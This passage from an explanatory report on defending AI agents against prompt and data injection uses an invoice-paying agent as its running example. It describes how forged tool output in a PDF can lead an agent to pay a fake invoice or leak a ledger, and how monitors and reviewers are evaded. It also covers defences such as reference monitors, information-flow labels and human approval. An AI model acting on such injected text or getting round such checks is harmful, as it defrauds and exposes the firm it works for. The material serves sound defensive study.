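The GitHub comment doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. The agent still does what the developer asked, but it is mistaken about who wrote the comment. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. In the earlier notation, it succeeds when

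LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The model treats the attacker's text as trusted data instead of as an instruction.

A dishonest supplier could use this against the invoice agent. The supplier sends an invoice for 4,900 euros for goods that nobody ordered, and the PDF includes text that looks like a response from the ledger tool showing a matching order. The agent concludes that it has already looked up the order, and pays. The supplier is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit, and as far as the agent can tell, it has followed the instruction in its system prompt to match every invoice to an order. Choi and colleagues attacked the coding agents in a similar way, and the agents approved a harmful change to a program after reading a fake record of a code review.

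These attacks work because a model can mistake similar characters for the punctuation that separates fields in the data a tool returns. An ordinary program accepts only the exact punctuation, but the models often accepted imitations. Removing every character that might serve as an imitation stopped most of the attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. With one common data format, it reduced the models' accuracy on records without attacks from 81–85% to 68–72%.

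Choi and colleagues first tested six standalone models from late 2025. The attacks succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with the same data format, and in 33% to 100% with web pages. They then built an agent on GPT-5.2 and ran it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving services such as email, banking and file storage. In those tests, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 injected instructions.

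This gap probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The 935 instructions came from an existing public benchmark, and developers have trained models against attacks like these for years, whereas the data injections were new. Choi and colleagues suggest training models against those as well. Still, the results show that a model can score nearly perfectly against injected instructions and still be seriously vulnerable to false data.

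Data injection is also harder for a monitor to detect. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action fits the user's request, allowed 94 of them, since paying an invoice fits a request to pay invoices. It referred the other 14 to a human reviewer but gave the right reason for only one.

A simple countermeasure is to label each field with a random string that outsiders can't guess. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, labels the buttons on a page this way, and Choi and colleagues failed to make it click the wrong button. In the AgentDojo tests, random labels reduced successful data injections from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction, and the agent included it in the total without checking its label. The only defence that stopped all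 108 attacks tracked where each piece of data came from, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

### Success rates in recent system cards

System cards now report how often injected instructions succeed. The figures depend heavily on the number of attempts and the attacker's effort. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports several tests, some of which it also ran with detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions.

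| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Success without injection detectors | Success with added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 10 | 0.7% | – |
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
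| Stronger trained attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, 14 scenarios operating a computer's screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Prepared attacks, 110 browser scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

The first three rows come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which collected 1,804 attacks devised in public competitions. Fable 5.1 resisted them better than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, in 9.2% of cases within 15 attempts, and against most others in 24% to 53%. In the scenarios most like the invoice agent's work, where the model calls tools instead of writing code or operating a screen, attacks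 on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0% even with 15 attempts.

But these attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false confidence. The results also change when the benchmark's contents change. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave its rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results.

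The coding results are much worse because an older model answered many of the requests in place of Fable 5.1. This happens when Anthropic's classifiers, which look for dangerous requests about computer security or biology, flag a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model answered about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A firm that had approved Fable 5.1 for its agent would therefore also need to know how the older model behaves. Such substitutions are probably less common for an agent that handles invoices, since they affected under 10% of tool-use requests in Gray Swan's benchmark.

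Both trained attackers had practised on the scenarios Anthropic used for the test. Anthropic calls this a permissive assumption, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. That description is fair for a firm that built its own invoice agent. It applies less to a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private.

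### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that probability below 1%, the firm would need a per-attempt success rate of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

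Real attempts aren't fully independent, so repeating them raises the chance of success less than independence would imply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model, from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, show the same pattern. When the model operated a computer's screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would reach 98% after 20, but the measured figure was 78.6% even after 200.

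This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and further attempts on the rest achieve little. When *p* varies between scenarios with an average of *p̄*, the average chance of at least one success is at most 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ. The 63% is therefore an upper estimate of the chance that someone succeeds at least once by trying the same kinds of attack 1,000 times against one agent.

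An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it, because *p* then rises with further attempts. The formula also doesn't apply in the same way to an attacker who sends one PDF to many firms. At an average success rate of 0.1%, a million copies would hijack about 1,000 agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the firms all use the same model, successes will tend to cluster, so most PDFs will fail everywhere and a few will work almost everywhere.

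### Better training and the limits of the design

One view is that developers will eliminate the problem through training, and there is considerable evidence for it. On the same benchmark, with 15 attempts allowed, the attack success rate fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for its successor, Fable 5.1. No browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports an improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that a firm might well choose for routine invoices.

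The opposing view is that the weakness is inherent in the design, because a model reads trusted and untrusted text in one sequence and must let both influence what it does. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Agent data injection supports this view, because models trained to ignore instructions in documents were still vulnerable to false facts in them.

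The strongest evidence against relying on training comes from Gray Swan's improvements to its attacker. Against Claude Opus 5, the first trained attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on the 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Some of these successes were against the older model that answers in place of Opus 5, but others were against Opus 5 itself. A low attack success rate in a system card may therefore mean only that the model hasn't yet been tested against a strong enough attacker.

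Fable 5.1's record of no successful attacks in 2,826 direct answers is better evidence because the attacker was stronger. But even if those requests were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The classifiers may also have diverted the most dangerous attacks to the older model before Fable 5.1 could answer them.

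The two views partly concern different things. The design makes it impossible to guarantee that no document will hijack the agent, but hijackings could still become very rare. People can't reliably separate honest requests from fraudulent ones either, and firms still employ them to pay invoices. For the invoice agent, training has probably made crude hidden text in a PDF a small risk. It has not done the same for an attacker willing to practise on the same model for weeks, and a ledger with the prices of 200 suppliers may be worth that effort. The firm can reduce what such an attacker gains by limiting what a hijacked agent can do, for example by letting it send mail only to approved addresses.

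## Rules enforced at each action

A firm that lets its agent send mail only to approved addresses usually enforces that rule with a checkpoint between the model and its tools. The checkpoint applies the same rule to every tool call, whatever the reason for the call, so it doesn't have to detect that someone has hijacked the agent.

### Reference monitors

The idea comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the person running it may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

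- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

The third condition was a response to the operating systems of the time, which had more than 100,000 instructions and which Anderson considered virtually impossible to validate.

For an AI agent, the monitor is ordinary software that receives each tool call the model writes and either forwards it to the tool or refuses it. It has to run somewhere the agent can't edit, so a rule in the system prompt doesn't count, and neither does a settings file the agent has permission to change.

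If the invoice agent reads the ledger at 10:02 and tries to email a stranger at 10:03, its token is still valid. A monitor can take the earlier read into account, so it can refuse a harmful combination of actions even when the token permits each one.

There is also evidence that defences outside the model are harder to defeat. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment on twelve defences that train the model or scan its text. Most were reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nobody has yet tested fixed rules outside the model as severely, so the comparison is incomplete.

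### Schneider's theorem

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that observe each step a program takes and halt the program if the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens", because they have no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

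Let a run σ be the sequence of actions an agent takes, and let *P* be the set of runs that a rule permits. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ outside *P*, there is a number *i* such that

σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] means the first *i* actions of σ. In other words, every violation is complete by some definite step, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it.

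The rule "the agent never pays more than 5,000 euros at once" is a safety property. If the agent's 40th action is a payment of 6,000 euros, the run breaks the rule whatever the agent does next. A monitor can prevent this by refusing the payment.

Rules that require something to happen eventually, such as "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice", are called liveness properties, not safety properties. The monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken this rule, because however long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it next. Halting the agent wouldn't enforce the rule either, since a halted agent pays nothing.

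A deadline turns this rule into a safety property, because an invoice that is unpaid after 30 days has definitely missed a 30-day limit. But a monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. So there are some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce, even though every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

The theorem applies to monitors that can only halt a program. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce some other rules. For example, the firm's software could pay any approved invoice that the agent had left until the last day, although it would then be doing part of the agent's job.

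### A two-state rule for the invoice agent

Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A machine with two states can enforce this rule. The same machine can enforce the firm's rule for the invoice agent, which is that once the agent has read the ledger, no mail may leave the firm except to a named auditor.

| State | Agent reads the ledger | Agent mails the auditor or a colleague | Agent mails anyone else | Agent does anything else |
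| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unread | Allow, and change the state to Read | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The next table shows two traces run through this machine. In the first, the agent has received the PDF with the hidden white text, and in the second, an ordinary invoice for the same amount. The monitor refuses forbidden calls but lets the agent continue instead of stopping it. Schneider shows that this doesn't change which rules monitors can enforce.

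| Step | Hijacked trace | Decision | Honest trace | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the email and PDF | Allow | Read the email and PDF | Allow |
| 2 | Read the ledger | Allow, change to Read | Find the order in the ledger | Allow, change to Read |
| 3 | Mail an extract to an outside address | Refuse | Pay 1,600 euros | Allow |
| 4 | Find the order in the ledger | Allow | Mail the supplier a confirmation | Refuse |
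| 5 | Pay 1,600 euros | Allow | – | – |
| 6 | Mail the supplier a confirmation | Refuse | – | – |

The rule prevents the leak even though the monitor never examined the PDF. But it also blocks the confirmation in both traces. The agent looks up every order before paying, so under this rule it can never confirm a payment to a supplier.

The firm could restore the confirmations by having its payment software send a standard message with no text from the model. That wouldn't help when a supplier asks why the firm paid only part of an invoice, because answering requires both the ledger and an email.

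The firm also has to decide when the state returns to Unread. If it resets the state whenever the agent starts a new session with an empty context window, an agent that saved a note of some prices on Monday could mail that note to a stranger on Tuesday without reading the ledger again.

### Ways around the checkpoint

Schneider warns that a rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, even obscure ones. The invoice agent's payment tool has a reference field that the supplier can read. A hijacked agent could put another supplier's prices in that field, and the two-state machine would allow it because its rule covers emails, not payments. The firm could close this gap by accepting only an order number as the reference, but someone would have to notice the gap first.

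Some tools let an agent bypass the monitor. For example, an agent that can run commands on its own machine can send mail without using the mail tool. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that sends all outside actions through one gateway. Network rules let only the gateway connect to the outside world, so a program that tries to avoid it can't reach a mail server.

The gateway can't check tools that run somewhere else, such as a web search on the model developer's servers. The firm would have to disable such a tool or replace it with one of its own.

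### Labels for secrecy and origin

The two-state rule is crude because it treats all emails alike, regardless of content, once the agent has read the ledger. Information-flow control is more precise. It labels data and keeps the labels attached when software copies or combines the data. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, distinguishes confidentiality labels, which track how sensitive the data are, from integrity labels, which track how trustworthy they are.

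Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that uses both. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read something. Anyone who reads a combination of two items learns about both, so

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For integrity, anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

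Suppose the firm, its auditor and supplier A may all read supplier A's order. If the invoice agent looks up only that order, it can still mail supplier A a confirmation. But if it loads the whole ledger, it combines the orders of 200 suppliers, and only the firm and its auditor may read the result. The monitor would block the confirmation, as the two-state machine did. So the labels help only if the ledger tool can return a single order.

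FIDES applies two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of action or its details. It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. A firm can relax the first policy for particular details, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address.

Anything in the context window may influence the model's output, so FIDES gives that output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the invoice agent had read one email from outside the firm, all its later tool calls would be untrusted, and it could no longer pay anybody.

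### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading

The remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two models and an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the procedure:

1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
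2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against the firm's policies before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in a PDF can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the PDF. The instruction can still change a value, such as an email address that the quarantined model extracts. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the PDF, so a policy can block emails to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks.

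FIDES lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. It puts untrusted tool results into variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names. If the planning model needs information from the contents, it can send a quarantined model a query with a limited set of possible answers.

For the invoice agent, the question could be which open order an invoice matches. With 63 open orders and the option "none", there are 64 possible answers, so at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits can pass from the PDF to the planning model, far too little to carry an instruction. The agent then gets the supplier's name and the amount from the ledger, which the firm trusts. The policy must accept a choice from a short list as a basis for payment. A dishonest supplier could still trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong order, but couldn't invent a payee or an amount.

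### Test results for CaMeL and FIDES

Both systems ran the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent and was correspondingly more expensive to run.

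Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows successful injections, after they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
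| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every injection even for the ordinary agent, so the main benefit of FIDES is that it completes more legitimate tasks under those checks. Across the four environments, FIDES with checks completes an average of 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the unprotected agent.

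Some of this loss comes from the model. GPT-4o often confused the names of variables, and when Costa and colleagues replaced it with OpenAI's o1, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models would probably do better. But many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked those tasks by design. The invoice agent's job is much like these tasks.

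Labels also miss some leaks. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or combines, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent replies to a supplier only when the firm's balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance even though the email contains no ledger data. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such systems, warns that an attacker may be able to leak information efficiently this way. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

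CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent harm from text that people read. Text in a PDF could cause the quarantined model to omit a disputed charge from the summary it writes for the head of accounts, and no tool call would break a rule.

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the software treats data as trusted and public if it comes from a tool that a developer forgot to label. If the firm installed a new PDF reader without labelling it, the hidden white text would count as trusted. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft is asking developers whether they would accept that.

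Other work from 2026 is meant to interfere less with legitimate tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, as long as each call respects the labels, whereas a quarantined model in CaMeL can't use any tools.

### Plans, contracts and liveness

CaMeL's plan exists before the agent acts, so software can examine all of it in advance. Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to this analysis, because the software has information about future actions. Nikolaou and colleagues use this analysis in CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that can also check rules about what must happen.

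CaMeLoT turns the plan into a machine with a finite number of states and marks where the plan calls each tool or uses untrusted data. Software called a model checker then searches every possible path through the machine for one that breaks a rule. No tool runs until the plan passes this check. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and revises the plan.

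This makes it possible to enforce a simple behavioural contract, which is a software-checkable statement of what an agent must do, may do and must never do in a task. The table gives a contract for the invoice agent. AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path".

| Clause | In temporal logic | Can a monitor that only halts the agent enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
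| Pay only after looking up the order | AG(pay ⇒ ledger read) | Yes |
| After reading the ledger, send no outside mail except to the auditor | AG(ledger read ⇒ no other outside mail) | Yes |
| Confirm every payment to the supplier by mail | AG(pay ⇒ AF confirm) | No |
| Use only the mail, ledger and payment tools | AG(no other tool) | Yes |

The first three clauses contradict each other. The agent must read the ledger to make a payment, but reading the ledger bars it from mailing the supplier, and the third clause requires it to mail the supplier a confirmation. A model checker would reject every plan that includes a payment, so the firm would discover the mistake before any supplier complained about a missing confirmation.

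CaMeLoT can also derive a contract from the user's request. A language model proposes obligations from a fixed list of types, and ordinary code translates them into logic, rejecting any that mention an unknown tool. The contract covers an omission that security rules usually allow, which is stopping before the task is finished. The language model could still misread the request, and the software would then check the wrong contract.

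Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts, and seven plans that each broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT works as intended but doesn't show how often firms need such rules. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeLoT completed 51 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 49.

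The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops and treats any value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's origin in advance. A plan that passes can still fail. For example, the checker can establish that every path includes a payment, but the bank may be offline when the agent tries to pay.

### Policy languages and who writes the rules

Firms write rules for a monitor in a policy language, which software can evaluate in the same way every time. CaMeL's policies are short Python functions, and AAGATE uses a specialised language called Rego. Progent, another system from 2025, has rules about which tools an agent may call and with what details. In plain words, a rule for the invoice agent might be:

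A rule can allow a payment if the supplier is approved, the amount is at most 5,000 euros, and the firm has not already paid for the order.

The last condition would block a second payment to the supplier who sent the 4,900-euro invoice again under a new number. It would also block the second instalment on an order the firm had agreed to pay for in two parts. Nobody can foresee every such case, so it matters what the monitor does when no rule applies. If it refuses any action that no rule permits, unforeseen harm is less likely, but staff will have to handle more legitimate requests that were refused.

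Writing good rules requires someone who understands the firm's business and every tool the agent uses. Some systems pass part of this work to a language model. AAGATE uses one to translate written regulations into Rego, which people can inspect. Progent uses one to write rules for the task and update them as the agent reads new material. If that material includes an attacker's text, it might cause the model to loosen the rules.

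Narisetty and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three of AgentDojo's environments. Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, so that Progent's rule-writing model might permit it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time. They suggest that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may partly reflect a weak attack. When under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

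This is encouraging for fixed rules, but only one small test of one system. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which a dishonest supplier would probably attempt. The rule-writing problem also has a simpler remedy than better models. A system called Conseca writes the rules for each task using only trusted information, so a malicious PDF can't influence them.

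### Human confirmation of single actions

A person can judge cases that no rule anticipated, such as the second instalment. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's harness can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits until someone agrees to an action. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a developer can send refused calls to a person, who may allow them. That person reviews only calls that break a rule, which should mean far fewer requests than approving every call.

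The two-state rule may still produce too many requests. Suppose the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day. The head of accounts would receive 40 requests a day to let the agent mail a supplier after reading the ledger. If one request in 10,000 came from a hijacked agent, a bad request would arrive about once every 250 working days, and by then the head of accounts would very likely have stopped reading the requests. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that consent from a person can't keep up with agents working at full speed.

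More precise rules reduce the number of requests for approval. For example, if the ledger tool returns one order at a time, the labels allow ordinary confirmations, and the head of accounts is asked only about unusual ones. This leaves time to carefully check requests where a mistake would be expensive.

The content of the approval request also matters. Microsoft's prompt shows the tool's name and the label that caused the refusal, which Microsoft describes as coarse. A more useful prompt would show the message's recipient and full text, copied directly from the tool call. A summary by the agent is less reliable because a deceived agent will pass on the deception, as the coding agents did with the fake maintainer's fix.

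With the full email on the screen, the head of accounts would probably notice a ledger extract going to an unknown address. But a payment of 4,900 euros to an approved supplier looks normal even when the matching order is fake. To catch the fake order, the head of accounts would have to look it up in the ledger, which is the work the firm bought the agent to do.

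## Judging behaviour from actions and stated reasoning

Software can read every trace, even when there are too many orders for the head of accounts to look up. Behavioural monitoring estimates how well an agent's trace fits the task its principal gave it. A monitor usually scores each trace or tool call and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Unlike a fixed rule, it can flag behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but it can also be wrong. Its detection rate is the share of hijacked or off-task behaviour it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary behaviour it flags.

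### Comparison with the agent's past

Some monitors learn what is normal for an agent and flag departures from it. Microsoft offers this for agents registered in Entra, with a separate baseline for each agent. The service looks for anomalies such as an agent using resources it doesn't usually use, signing in more often than usual, or trying and failing to reach resources it has no permission for. These detections contribute to a risk level of high, medium or low, and Microsoft has a standard policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. All the detections currently run offline, so a block may come after the harm. The ledger leak would probably not trigger a block anyway, because the invoice agent uses the mail server and the ledger every day.

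Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, examine the order and content of tool calls instead. Their system needs only each tool's inputs and outputs and the sequence of calls, which a gateway can record without access to the agent's prompt or reasoning. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The system collects traces of normal work and infers from the order of calls which tools depend on which others.
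2. It splits the traces into short sequences that recur, such as reading an invoice, finding the order and paying.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs, for example which kinds of order lead to which payments.
4. When a new trace arrives, the system checks whether its sequences have occurred before and, if so, whether the usual conditions hold. It flags the trace if either check fails.

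Mailing a ledger extract to a stranger would be a new sequence. A payment that relied on a fake ledger response in a PDF would also be one, because the trace would contain no ledger call before it. But the second invoice for the same 4,900 euros would produce the same sequence as any legitimate invoice.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system flagged 93.3% of the abnormal procurement traces, and 93.0% of its alarms were correct. Without the learned rules, the same model flagged 75.7%. About half the test traces were abnormal, so the system would have wrongly flagged around 7% of the normal ones. At that rate, if the invoice agent handled 40 invoices a day, the firm would receive about three false alarms. In a trial at a technology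 company, the system flagged 132 of 140 traces in which the company's testers had disturbed the usual sequence.

### Baselines for an agent that keeps changing

A baseline is useful only while the agent's normal behaviour stays roughly the same. In an interview with the software engineering podcast SE Radio, security researcher Max Corbridge points out that strict limits are difficult to set on a system when nobody knows exactly how it will behave. He advises firms to define good behaviour before they deploy an agent. This is easier for a payroll program than for an agent told to "handle the supplier invoices".

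The work also changes. When the firm starts a thousand copies of the invoice agent at the end of the month, sign-ins rise sharply for an innocent reason. When it switches to a new model, the agent may start looking up every order twice or paying invoices in batches. The firm then has to either deal with a large number of alarms or let the monitor accept new behaviour as normal for a period, including any attack that happens in that time. Old behaviour can also be a problem. TraceAegis never discards a relationship between tools that it has learned, so it still treats a retired model's behaviour as normal for its successor.

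In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested how well detectors cope with change. They trained several on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from five kinds of work, then hid the names of some tools to simulate new ones. The false-alarm rate of a detector that reads the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% when every tool name was visible to 73.7% when all were hidden. They partly fixed this by also hiding tool names at random during training, which kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

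Abbasi and colleagues found no such remedy for detectors that fail on a different set of traces. None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on traces from AgentDojo. One of them, which counts words and phrases, was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself, but it had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark's stock attack text. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the ordinary ones. Other detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can choose. When they lengthened the injected text, one of these detectors went from catching 77% of attacks to catching 3%.

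Detectors have performed poorly on ordinary traffic before. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged two-thirds of benign data. A firm that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own invoices before relying on the vendor's figures.

### A second model as reviewer

A monitor can avoid the need for a baseline by asking whether an action serves the task, however unusual the action is. This takes some understanding of language, so the monitor is itself a language model:

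1. Before a tool call runs, software sends the reviewing model the task, the calls so far and the proposed call.
2. The reviewer works out what the call would do and compares this with what the principal asked for.
3. It allows the call or flags it, sometimes with a reason.
4. The software runs the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

For example, the reviewer sees the agent's instruction to handle supplier invoices and its proposed email containing the prices of 200 suppliers. Nothing in the task calls for this email, so the reviewer can flag it without reading the PDF that prompted it.

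The reviewer can also read the agent's reasoning, which many current models write out before they act, although some model companies give customers only a summary. If the invoice agent wrote that it was sending the ledger because of an instruction in the document, that would be very direct evidence of an injection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Its reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they could contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes tool results because they could contain injected instructions aimed at the reviewer.

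In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results to the reviewer's input made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic considers monitoring the model's reasoning a useful complement to this design. The reviewer may still block an action when a model hides its reasoning, and monitoring may reveal a problem in the reasoning even if the model's actions look harmless.

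### Test results for model-based monitors

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the reviewer that missed most of the data injections in Choi and colleagues' tests. Like auto mode's reviewer, it doesn't receive tool results. The table shows its results with two models and Anthropic's results for auto mode. The AlignmentCheck figures are for whole traces, while the auto mode figures are for single actions.

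| Monitor | Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| Auto mode, fast check only | Real coding work | 93.4% | 8.5% |
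| Auto mode, both checks | Real coding work | 83% | 0.4% |

AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks without training on either, which none of the trained detectors did. However, its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so those results may be somewhat inflated. False-alarm rates are higher on AgentDrift partly because more than a quarter of its ordinary traces were designed to look suspicious. The stronger model did much better on one benchmark and worse on the other, so a firm can't assume that upgrading the reviewer will reduce false alarms.

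For auto mode, the false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but the detection rate comes from only 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

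These error rates look better when compared with people's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

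Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the gap is large, and it supports the worry that the head of accounts would stop reading approval requests.

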